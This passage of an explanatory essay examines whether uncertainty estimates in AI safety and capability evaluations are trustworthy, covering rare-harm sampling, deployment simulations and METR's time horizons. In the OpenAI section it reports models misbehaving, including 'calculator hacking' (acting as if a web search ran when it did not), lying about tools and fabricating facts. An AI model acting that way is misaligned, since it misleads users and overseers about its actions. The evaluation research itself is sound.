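Here k is the number of replies drawn from the proposal, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if reply xᵢ is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The original model gives that exact reply with probability p(xᵢ), and the proposal gives it with probability q(xᵢ). Evaluators with access to the model can calculate both, because a language model assigns a probability to every token it writes.

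Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 times and the proposal does so once in 10 times, with each harmful reply 1,000 times as likely under the proposal as under the original model. In 500 samples from the proposal, about 50 replies will be harmful, and each is given a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000, with a standard error of about 13% of its value. Ordinary sampling would take about 550,000 replies to reach the same precision, and 500 ordinary replies would have a 95% chance of including no harmful ones.

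Real proposals make some harmful replies much more likely and others only slightly more likely, so the weights p/q vary and the reduction in samples is smaller. Angell and colleagues report that they matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

As long as the proposal can produce every harmful reply that the original can, the estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over endless repetitions equals the true rate. But an evaluator runs it once, and a single estimate can be far off.

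### What agreement with brute force can show

For each request, Angell and colleagues compared an importance sampling estimate from 1,000 replies with the brute-force rate from 10,000. The two figures agreed well for most requests. Importance sampling came closer to the brute-force rate than ordinary sampling did with the same number of replies. On 40 harmless requests that might tempt a model to flatter the user or invent facts, it did at least as well as ordinary sampling at every sample size.

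That is good evidence for the point estimates, at rates that 10,000 samples can measure. Angell and colleagues do not report a coverage test.

The brute-force estimate used as the reference is also uncertain. If a request produces a harmful reply at a true rate of one in 10,000, then 10,000 samples will contain no harmful replies about 37% of the time. Even if 10,000 samples contain ten harmful replies, the exact 95% interval for the rate runs from 0.05% to 0.18%.

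Angell and colleagues left out requests for which brute force found no harmful replies, which biases the reference rates upward. Among requests with a true rate of one in 10,000, those that remain have an average reference rate of 1.6 in 10,000. At a true rate of one in 100,000, any remaining request has a reference rate of at least one in 10,000, so a perfect estimate would look at least ten times too low. The same judge also scored both sets of replies, so the estimates and reference rates could agree closely while sharing the judge's mistakes.

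A proper coverage test looks feasible for one request. With a true rate of one in 10,000, ten million ordinary replies would be enough to measure the reference rate to within about 6%. A thousand estimates would take another 500,000 replies, because each would need 500 fresh ones rather than a resample from one pool. The total of 10.5 million is smaller than the number of replies behind the table.

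### When the proposal misses a kind of harm

Suppose a model gives away dangerous information openly in 1 in 10,000 replies and within a story in 1 in 1,000, so the true harmful rate is 0.11%. Under the proposal distribution, open compliance occurs in 1 in 10 replies, but the story occurs in only 1 in 100,000.

Of samples of 500 replies from this proposal, 99.5% contain no story. The estimate from such a sample is about 0.01%, which is 11 times too low, yet its 95% margin of error is only about 0.003 percentage points. The margin is calculated only from the replies in the sample, so it can't account for a kind of reply that never appeared.

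In the other 0.5% of evaluations, the sample includes a story with a weight of 0.001/0.00001, or 100, which raises the estimate to about 20%. These rare, large overestimates make the estimator unbiased. The interval is wide enough to include the true rate only in these evaluations, so the "95%" interval actually covers the true rate about 0.5% of the time.

Brute-force sampling would do better here. A sample of 500 replies from the original model would contain at least one story 39% of the time, and a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten. Brute-force sampling therefore guards well against this failure at rates around one in 1,000, but it gives little protection at one in a million, where evaluators need importance sampling most.

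Drawing half of the replies from the original model is a partial safeguard. It caps every weight at 2, so a single story can't badly distort the estimate. But about 78% of the time, a sample of 500 replies would still contain none of the stories.

Some numbers in the rewording experiment by Angell and colleagues might come from this failure. They had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each and estimated the harmful rate for every version. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was five in a trillion for the original wording and 0.15% for the worst rewrite. For the same request to Qwen2.5-7B, the estimates were exactly zero and 14%. The researchers take such gaps as evidence that harmful rates depend heavily on wording. This is plausible, and extra sampling of the worst rewrites agreed with the high estimates. But ordinary sampling can't confirm a rate of five in a trillion,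 and a proposal that missed the most likely kinds of harmful reply to the original wording could have produced the same number.

Long replies make the problem worse because a reply's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. If the proposal gives each token of a 300-token reply 1% too little probability, the reply's weight is 1.01³⁰⁰, or about 20. The same error compounds further over an agent's run, which can be many thousands of tokens long.

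### Repeating the estimate does not reveal the error

On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, importance sampling often gives an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens, although brute-force sampling shows that they do occur. Wu and Hilton also proposed a method that works on the model's internal activations. It avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu developed a third method, which is less biased, but its errors vary more from token to token.

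They also reran their method on the same tokens and found that the estimates changed little compared with that scatter. The method makes nearly the same error each time, so an evaluator who used the spread of repeated estimates as an error bar would probably get a range that was too narrow. The error can be seen only by comparing the estimates with the reference.

Even 4.3 billion samples give imprecise reference probabilities for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only 4.3 times on average, so the standard error of its estimate is about 48% of its probability. Parulekar and Liu repeated their comparison without the noisiest reference values and found that their method's advantage was concentrated among rare events.

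Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, come closer to a coverage test. They estimated the probabilities of more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, in models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Each event had an independently estimated reference probability. They repeated each estimate and measured the distance from the reference within which 95% of the results fell. For events rarer than one in ten million on the smaller model, with 128 samples per estimate, this distance averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16.

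An evaluator could turn that into an error bar by dividing a new estimate by 16 for the lower bound and multiplying it by 16 for the upper bound. This range would accurately reflect the method's record, but it would be reliable only if the new event resembled the tested ones. Yang and colleagues needed events whose probability they could verify, such as whether certain tokens appear in a text. An agent's decision to delete a database may be harder to estimate.

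### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

A deployed model also meets queries that no evaluator thought of, and some will be worse than any in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the worst of them. Their method starts with each test query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that one reply to it shows the harmful behaviour. It then uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample:

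1. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share of queries scoring higher) = aψ + b.
3. Extend the line to the point where the share is 1/n. The score there gives the forecast for the worst of n deployment queries.

The straight line means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies ln p by the same factor. If the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top query in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third. It should shrink by a third again at 10,000 queries, to −2.67, and again at 100,000, to −1.78, so the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is 1.7%. If the top query in 1,000 had instead come out at 10⁻⁴·⁵, the forecast would be only 0.3%. Small errors in the test grow as the line is extrapolated further, and the fit uses just ten points.

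Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 held-out queries. In most of these experiments, they replaced the chance of any harmful reply with the probability of one fixed harmful answer or a keyword in it, which takes much less compute to calculate.

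About 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. A safety decision would need error bars that warn of those cases, and these accuracy figures don't test whether any error bars do so.

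The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. The method forecasts the level that one query in n exceeds. The worst of n queries exceeds that level 63% of the time, so even a perfect forecast of it would be too low that often. Jones and colleagues say that an unbiased method would be too low only half the time, so the method leans further towards caution than they suggest.

Angell and colleagues built on this work by replacing the fixed answers with their importance sampling estimates. They used 30% of their 7,725 rewrites to predict the worst elicitation probability among the rest, and the predictions were close. This test was easier because they split the rewrites at random, so nearly every original request probably had versions in both groups. They also used the observed distribution without fitting a tail, so their method gave zero probability to any query worse than the worst one already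 seen.

### Reaching the tail in steps

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate small probabilities without extrapolation. Their method, RARETRAP, expresses one small probability as a product of larger ones. It sends the model 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that produce the most extreme behaviour. It then makes small random changes to those prompts, keeps the changed versions that still meet the cut-off for the top 100, and repeats the process from the new group. Each step multiplies the probability by 0.1.

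In one experiment, the extreme behaviour was a reply of at least 20,000 tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The three successive cut-offs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. A tenth of the replies at each stage passed the cut-off, and about a third of the final group reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate was therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. It required 3,700 replies, and ordinary sampling would have found about one such case in the same number.

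Eshra and colleagues studied two behaviours, overlong replies and endless repetition, which waste computing power but are not harmful in the sense of the other studies. The prompts are random strings of tokens, generated with the help of a second language model. Switching to a different second model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. The estimates therefore apply to an artificial set of prompts, and the researchers say they do not measure how often the behaviours occur in real use.

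Eshra and colleagues ran RARETRAP five times in each of four settings and compared the results with brute-force sampling. The average of the five runs fell inside the brute-force 95% interval in every setting, as did most single runs. This supports RARETRAP's point estimates, but it doesn't test error bars for RARETRAP, because the intervals came from brute force. Such a test would need many more than 20 runs, and the error bars would have to account for clustering, because all the prompts in a later group descend from the same 100. Eshra and colleagues limit their claims about accuracy to the range that brute force could check.

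### Forecasts compared with what happened after release

A more demanding test is to predict how often a model will misbehave with real users, then count how often it does. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an older model, removed its last reply, and had the new model write a replacement. An AI judge checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the rates it found served as forecasts. After release, the same judge checked about 700,000 real conversations with the new model.

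The main forecasts were for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. The team registered a first set before the release, then improved the simulation and registered a second set in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The comparison is therefore blind, though the final forecasts came too late to inform the decision to release.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across several releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2.

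Williams and colleagues report no coverage test, but their published rates allow a rough one. The study had about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2, which it used for the forecasts. Assuming each forecast rests on that many simulated replies, only 11 of the 20 exact 95% intervals for sampling error contain the observed rate, two of them barely. Allowing for sampling error in the observed rates doesn't change the count. Actual coverage is thus about 55%, with a Monte Carlo error of around 11 percentage points.

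| Behaviour | Forecast per 100,000 | Sampling-only 95% interval | Observed per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198 | 179 to 218 | 207 |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 2.4 to 9.2 | 3.7 |
| Hate | 25 | 19 to 33 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 127 | 112 to 144 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 0.3 to 4.4 | 35 |

Eight of the nine misses were underestimates, the more dangerous kind of error. Simulating more replies would only narrow the intervals and make coverage worse. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product. When Williams and colleagues removed that source of error by comparing simulations with each other, the largest discrepancy was a factor of about 2.5.

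The past results suggest a better error bar, running from each forecast divided by 3.6 to the forecast multiplied by 3.6. This range would have covered 19 of the 20 observed rates. The factor of 3.6 was derived from those same rates, so it still needs to be tested on the next release.

A forecast also has to be more accurate than assuming that nothing will change. Over all 20 behaviours, the simulation was no more accurate than reusing GPT-5.2's rates. But developers most need warning of larger changes, and the simulation was more accurate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

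The same judge marked both sets of replies, so the comparison can't detect harm that the judge always misses. It also can't cover the rarest behaviours. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, even a simulation of one million conversations would contain no example about 90% of the time.

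## A widely used measure re-examined: METR's time horizons

The time horizon is one of the best-known measures of what AI agents can do, but nobody can check it against events after release, as OpenAI could check its forecasts by counting misbehaviour. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which it expects the system to succeed half the time. METR reads this length off a curve fitted to test results, so the error bar depends on the curve as well as the data. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR tends to prioritise measurements relevant to the risks of autonomous AI.

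METR publishes its data and code, and several people inside and outside METR have used them to test how much the horizons change when an assumption is changed. Such reanalysis can show which errors the interval leaves out, but it can't measure coverage.

### From 228 tasks to one number

Most of the reanalyses use a set of 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* explains that this set replaced one of 170 tasks in January 2026. The tasks take people from a second to just under 30 hours. METR pays skilled people to do a task, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If nobody tried the task or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates the time.

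Each AI system then attempts each task about six to eight times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, separately for each system:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Tasks from large families count for less, so a family of 16 tasks has four times the influence of a standalone task.

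Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon in March 2026, at about 12 hours for 50% success and about 1 hour 10 minutes for 80%. Those figures imply a β of about 0.6. The fitted chance of success is then 98% for a one-minute task, 91% for a 15-minute task and 37% for a 30-hour task. Even the longest tasks are too short for the fitted chance to fall far below 50%, so few results constrain that end of the curve.

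METR computes the interval with a three-level bootstrap, which resamples task families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time. This accounts for the clustering of attempts within tasks and of tasks within families. However, bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow with few items, and only 31 of the tasks take eight hours or more. Resampling the attempts widens the interval, because a task's observed success rate already includes random variation from its few attempts, and resampling adds that variation a second time. It is unclear from theory alone which effect is larger.

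### A penalty on steep curves

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code fitted curves with a penalty on β², a technique called regularisation, which made every curve slightly shallower than the best-fitting one. Alexander Barry's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a METR research note, describes the mistake and its effects. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and changed those of older systems less.

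The error moved the 50% points of strong and weak systems in opposite directions because most tasks are shorter than a strong system's 50% point and longer than a weak system's. Suppose the data firmly establish that a strong system succeeds on 80% of attempts at one-hour tasks. With a β of 0.6, its curve reaches 50% at about 10 hours, and flattening the curve by 5% moves that point to 11.4 hours. For a weak system that succeeds on 20% of attempts at one-hour tasks, the 50% point is at 6 minutes, and the same flattening moves it to 5.3 minutes. A system in the middle has plenty of tasks on both sides of its 50% point, so that point hardly moves.

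The bootstrap did not reveal the bias, because every refit used the same penalty. A coverage test might not have revealed it clearly either. A correction of 20% means the old figure was 25% too high. A bias of that size would lower coverage only from 95% to about 91% for an interval as wide as the one METR gave for Claude Opus 4.5 in version 1.1, if the interval were otherwise correct. The average error would have shown the bias far more clearly. Over 500 simulated evaluations with a known horizon, a 25% bias would be about 13 times the Monte Carlo error in that average.

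### Better results, shorter horizon

AI systems sometimes fail tasks that ought to be trivial for them, and these failures distort the logistic curve. METR chooses the curve that makes the observed results most probable. This method penalizes failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% ten times as heavily as failure on one with a predicted rate of 50%. A few failures on easy tasks therefore flatten the whole curve, which lengthens a strong system's 50% horizon.

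Barry showed this by changing the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, but its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

Barry then fitted 11 other curves, including ones that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and ones that assume no particular shape. For recent systems, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. To compare the curves, Barry left out one task family at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and predicted the results on the missing family. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all systems predicted best, so the evidence against the headline curve doesn't depend on an unusual alternative. For Opus 4.6, the shared-slope curve gives a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, 30%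 below the headline figure.

A handful of tasks can affect the estimated horizon as much as the curve does. About 15% of the tasks are public, and without them the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference comes from RE-Bench, a set of five public tasks in AI research engineering. On one of them, Opus 4.5 failed every attempt and Opus 4.6 passed every one. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry takes the drop as a sign of how much a few tasks can change the estimate. The bootstrap does account for this kind of chance variation, since it resamples both task families and tasks.

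### Tasks of uncertain length

The bootstrap treats human times as exact. Barry compared repeated timings of the same tasks and estimated that 80% of single timings fall within about a factor of three of the true length. For researchers' estimates, the range is a factor of four. METR has measured times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

Noise of this kind adds scatter and can also inflate a system's 50% horizon. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose length someone overestimated, so a system that solves half of them gets credit for longer work than it did. As a rough check, Barry capped all recorded times at eight hours, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by 10% to 15%.

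Barry's other check was SIMEX, short for simulation and extrapolation. It estimates the effect of noise by adding more:

1. Estimate how noisy the recorded times are.
2. Add further noise of the same kind in several doses, with 200 simulated data sets for each dose, and refit the curve to each.
3. Find how the horizon changes as the dose increases.
4. Extend that trend backwards by one dose, to where the original noise would be gone.

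For Opus 4.6, one extra dose of noise multiplies the horizon by about 1.56 on average. Removing a dose divides it by the same number, which gives 7 hours 38 minutes. But across the central 95% of individual data sets, the effect of an extra dose ranged from no change to a 150% increase, so Barry can't rule out a true downward correction anywhere between 0% and 60%.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
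|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected curve | 12 h | about 1 h 10 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 h | over 2 h |
| One slope for all systems | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| SIMEX | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| One slope, with SIMEX | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Private tasks only, with SIMEX | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

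SIMEX can also make a correction that isn't needed. It assumes that recorded times scatter around the true ones. But suppose researchers record "8 hours" for a whole group of tasks whose true lengths scatter evenly around 8 hours. The recorded time is then right on average, and the 50% horizon needs no correction. Adding noise would still raise the horizon, so SIMEX would still extrapolate to a lower one. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this for a related quantity, and in a worked example SIMEX over-corrected that quantity by 5.5% to 9.9%. METR's estimated times could plausibly contain both kinds of error.

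METR ignores the time people spent on failed attempts, although a failure after ten hours suggests a long task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Carrying the uncertainty in human times through to the result widened the intervals by only 14%. But if all the human times were too long, or all too short, by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

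Shared errors of that sort, which resampling would not reveal, could make METR's recorded times too short or too long. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes how METR pays its testers a bonus for finishing faster than everyone else, which pushes recorded times down. METR thinks its times are probably too long for an expert at work, because testers lack the background that such an expert would have.

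### Runs that pass or fail together

METR's curve also treats all attempts at tasks of the same length as independent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 26 AI systems. If the attempts were independent, the system should pass every time or fail every time in about 60% of the sets of repeated runs, but this happened in 83%. METR had also noticed this pattern in GPT-5, which, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third, and has mixed results on the rest.

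This harms the error bars less than it seems to, because METR's bootstrap resamples whole tasks and families, so it doesn't count eight identical results as eight separate pieces of evidence. Nguyen and Fithian also point out that a curve fitted under a false independence assumption can still be a good curve.

METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian's more serious finding is that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes when they estimate the relationship from the data instead. In that range, a small improvement in ability produces a big jump in the horizon. Their curves predicted held-out results better than the shared-slope logistic on all 12 of their measures. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for some of these the new horizon fell outside METR's original 95% interval.

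An estimate outside the interval doesn't prove that the interval missed the true value, since the new estimate has its own errors. Still, the better predictions suggest that METR's curve was wrong there, and the bootstrap can't account for that because it fits the same type of curve every time.

METR's own revision points to the same range. When METR moved to the larger task set, it published old and new estimates for seven systems. Six of the new estimates fell inside the old intervals. The exception was a 2023 version of GPT-4, whose horizon dropped from 8.5 minutes (interval 4.0 to 16.1) to 3.6 minutes. The two sets share 155 tasks, so the old and new estimates should have been more likely to agree than if all the tasks had been new.

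The curves that Nguyen and Fithian compared are nearly identical for the strongest systems. But their comparison used the shared slope, so it doesn't settle Barry's question of whether each system should have its own. They also found that a general ability score, rescaled to minutes, almost matches METR's horizons, so METR may be ranking systems well even where the minutes mean little.

### Five minutes or forty-two

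Estimates of 80% horizons differ much more. Jonas Moss refitted METR's data with a Bayesian model that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. An 80% success rate can then mean 80% on a task of typical difficulty or 80% on average across all tasks of that length. Suppose one-hour tasks come in three equally common kinds, and a system succeeds on 20% of attempts at the hard kind, 80% at the middling kind and 98% at the easy kind. Its success rate is 80% on a typical one-hour task but 66% on average across all of them.

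Moss (2026) argued in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR reported the horizon for typical tasks and that users need the average. The average version gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80% horizon of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's 15 minutes.

Thomas Kwa, one of the main authors of METR's original paper, replied that its method is closer to measuring the average than typical tasks, because it fits all the tasks of a given length together and the hard ones already pull the curve down. For the newest system in Moss's chart, Kwa gave Moss's estimates as 110 minutes for typical tasks and 5 for the average, compared with METR's 42. Barry offered a different Bayesian model, which put the 80% horizons of recent leading systems at about twice METR's. Barry suspected that Moss's figures were so low because the analysis mixed up errors in estimated human times with real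 differences in difficulty.

Moss conceded that METR does not report the typical horizon, but doubted that it reports the average one either. Moss thinks that without the individual human timings, any 80% horizon depends largely on the choice of prior. That seems right, since three careful analyses of much the same data gave answers that differed by more than a factor of ten, and each analyst had a reasonable case. Moss also warned that the Bayesian intervals were too narrow, because they too treated human times as exact.

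Forecasts also depend on an assumption about how the horizons will grow. Moss fitted four growth curves to the horizons, and all four matched the past about equally well. With steady exponential growth, the 95% interval for when the 50% horizon reaches 125 years runs from June 2031 to October 2033. With accelerating growth, it runs from July 2028 to March 2032. Each interval is calculated as if its growth curve were correct, so neither includes the uncertainty about which curve is right.

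### A constant risk that looks like a falling one

Some researchers infer more than a time horizon from METR's curves. If an agent has the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, its success rate should halve each time the task's length increases by a fixed amount. The philosopher Toby Ord first thought METR's data fitted this pattern, but concluded in *Hazard rates for AI agents decline as a task goes on* (2026) that the risk falls as an agent gets further into a task.

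Zhao tested that inference on simulated tasks. Each task had a constant risk, but the risk differed from task to task. The usual fit gave a shape parameter of 0.532, where 1 means a constant risk and lower values mean a falling one.

Suppose, for example, that an agent's chance of success halves with every ten minutes of task length on the harder half of tasks, and with every ten hours on the easier half. Average success is then about 47% for one-hour tasks and 44% for two-hour tasks. It falls by 53 percentage points over the first hour and by only 4 over the second, even though the risk of failure per minute is constant within each task. The decline slows because the agent already fails nearly all the harder tasks at one hour.

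More data would only narrow the interval around 0.532. Zhao proves that METR's type of curve, however precisely measured, can never rule out a risk that rises during a task. The error is in what the parameter is taken to represent, and a coverage test would catch it only if the tester checked how often the intervals contained the true value for risk within tasks.

### The case that the intervals are wide enough

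METR doesn't claim much precision for its time horizons. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), Kwa wrote that the true figure could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. Kwa also called it pointless to care whether a new system is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The intervals apply only to tasks like METR's, and horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter. A horizon at 99% reliability can't be measured yet, because Kwa estimates that it would take about 300 very different tasks at each length. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

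Barry defends the intervals mainly by arguing that reasonable changes to the analysis generally leave the horizon inside them. On this view, the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction, and the bootstrap already includes it. The growth trend is more robust than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler's changes to the human times moved the doubling time by less than 10%, although METR's own change of task set shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

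The defence works against the claim that the horizons are wildly wrong, but it doesn't establish that the intervals have 95% coverage. An interval's width is meant to allow for random error, and bias leaves less room for it. Suppose the correct analysis would put the horizon halfway between METR's estimate and the lower end of the interval, on a logarithmic scale. The corrected figure would be well inside the interval, but if METR's method had that bias every time, its coverage would be about 83%. If the corrected figure were at the lower end, coverage would be about 50%.

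Every alternative analysis in the table for Opus 4.6 gives a shorter 50% horizon than METR's. This pattern looks more like bias than chance, although the analyses share most of their data and so aren't independent evidence, and allowing for failed human attempts would lengthen the estimated horizon.

### Planting a known horizon

METR's code could settle much of this if someone ran it on simulated systems whose horizons are known. The test would go roughly like this:

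1. Keep METR's structure of families, tasks and numbers of attempts. Choose a true 50% horizon, such as 1, 4, 12 or 24 hours.
2. Give each task a true length, then create a recorded length with errors as large as Barry estimated. Use larger errors for tasks that nobody has timed.
3. Make some families and some tasks harder than their length suggests, and adjust the spread until about 83% of the sets of repeated runs are unanimous, as in the real data.
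4. Simulate passes and failures, including a few slips on trivial tasks.
5. Run METR's code unchanged, bootstrap included, and record whether the interval contains the true horizon, which end it misses at, and how far off the estimate is.
6. Repeat 1,000 times for each true horizon.

The tester has to define the true horizon before starting. The sensible choice is the task length at which average success over new tasks from new families is 50%. The definition matters a lot for 80% horizons, as the exchange between Moss and Kwa showed. The test is also worth repeating with a curve that is flat between 2 and 30 minutes, and with human times that contain the kind of error SIMEX can't handle.

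Results for the 12-hour and 24-hour horizons would be the most informative. Good coverage at one hour, where the suite has many shorter and many longer tasks, would be little evidence of good coverage for a system that passes most of the suite. The tester should also count the simulations in which the fitted curve never reaches 50% within the range of task lengths, and treat them as METR would in practice.

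The test takes little computing. For each true horizon, 1,000 intervals with 1,000 refits each require a million curve fits, and Kwa mentions that METR already does about 300,000 to reproduce its results. The Monte Carlo error would be about 0.7 percentage points at 95% coverage.

Nobody appears to have published such a test for the version 1.1 intervals. Barry lists simulation as future work on the noise in task lengths. The closest test is in an appendix by Zhao, who simulated results on METR's real task lists and found that bootstrap intervals contained the true value 88% to 95% of the time. Those intervals were for the shape of the risk within tasks, not for the horizon, and the simulated data met the assumptions of the analysis. With 40 simulations per setting, the Monte Carlo error was 3 to 5 percentage points, too large to tell slight undercoverage from none.

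In November, METR extended its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which includes robustness checks and an appendix of time horizon diagnostics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than any in the earlier set. These tasks provide data to constrain the strongest systems' curves at long task lengths. They are also the hardest to time, so a planted-horizon test of the new version would need to include even larger errors in the recorded lengths.

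## Known effects planted in working pipelines

Running METR's code on simulated systems would test its curve and its bootstrap, but not the people who time the tasks or the agents that attempt them. Testers can cover more of a pipeline by planting a known effect in it while it runs with its real data, software and staff. Researchers in other sciences have done this for more than twenty years, sometimes with embarrassing results.

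### Brain scans without a task

Researchers use functional MRI (fMRI) to look for parts of the brain that become more active during a task. The software runs a test at each of many thousands of points and corrects for the number of tests, so that if a task has no effect, only 5% of studies should produce a false finding anywhere in the brain.

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, tested fMRI analysis software on scans of people who were resting. They analysed the scans as if these people had been doing a task, with invented timings, and ran 2 million group analyses. One common method, which looks for large clusters of neighbouring active points, produced false findings in up to 60% of analyses, when the permitted rate was 5%. Testing each point separately produced false findings in fewer than 5%.

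The published version, *Cluster failure* (2016), expanded the test to 3 million analyses and identified the main cause. The software modelled the similarity between neighbouring points as fading with distance along a bell curve. In real scans it fades more slowly, so chance produces large clusters more often than the software predicted. A simulation built on the same bell curve would not have revealed this error.

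A reply, *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, called the failure well known and pointed out that it arises only with a lenient cut-off for which points can join a cluster. But Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, estimated that at least 10% of 23,000 published fMRI studies had used the most problematic setting. In 18,000 further analyses, all with a strict cut-off for clusters, tightening the significance threshold from 5% to 1% removed only 31% of the false findings, when it should have removed 80%.

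Critics also questioned whether the true effect was zero, since resting people might share some pattern that matched the invented timings. Eklund and colleagues tested this by giving each person different timings, and the false findings did not become rarer. But the critics had a point, because a permutation test, which relies on fewer assumptions, also produced too many false findings in some single-group analyses, mostly with scans from one of the three sites. The researchers traced this to physiological noise, and cleaning the scans and using a two-sided test brought the rate down to 5%. Testers therefore have to check that data they expect to contain no effect actually contains none.

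### Laws that no state passed

Economists often estimate the effect of a law by comparing wage changes in the states that passed it with wage changes elsewhere. In *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004) tested this method on 21 years of real data on women's wages in the 50 US states. They picked 25 states and a starting year at random, pretended those states had passed a law, and repeated this hundreds of times.

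The standard analysis found a significant effect for 67.5% of the invented laws. Accounting for the economy shared by women in the same state and year reduced this to 44%. Most of the remaining false alarms occurred because a state with unusually high wages one year tends to have them the next. When the invented laws switched on and off in random years, the false alarm rate fell to 5%.

Bertrand and colleagues also planted a real effect by raising recorded wages by 2% wherever an invented law applied. In one version of the test, the standard analysis detected the effect 66% of the time. That rate is unimpressive because the analysis also reported an effect 49% of the time when there was none.

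In the same test, correcting for the correlation between years with a simple formula still left a false alarm rate of 24%, while a bootstrap that resampled whole states reduced it to 6.5%. Of 65 published papers with the problem, only five had tried to correct it, and four of those had used the kind of formula that failed in this test.

### Drugs that cannot cause ingrowing nails

Random assignment guarantees that an invented law has no effect. Drug-safety researchers who work from old health records can't assign anything at random, so they use negative controls, outcomes that the drug almost certainly doesn't cause. If the analysis finds that the drug affects these outcomes, something is wrong with the analysis.

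Results from only a few controls are hard to interpret. *Empirical confidence interval calibration for population-level effect estimation studies* (Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2018) describes a study of childhood diseases and multiple sclerosis that included broken arms, concussions and tonsillectomies as controls. Two of the three showed a significant association with multiple sclerosis. That might mean the study was biased or the researchers were unlucky.

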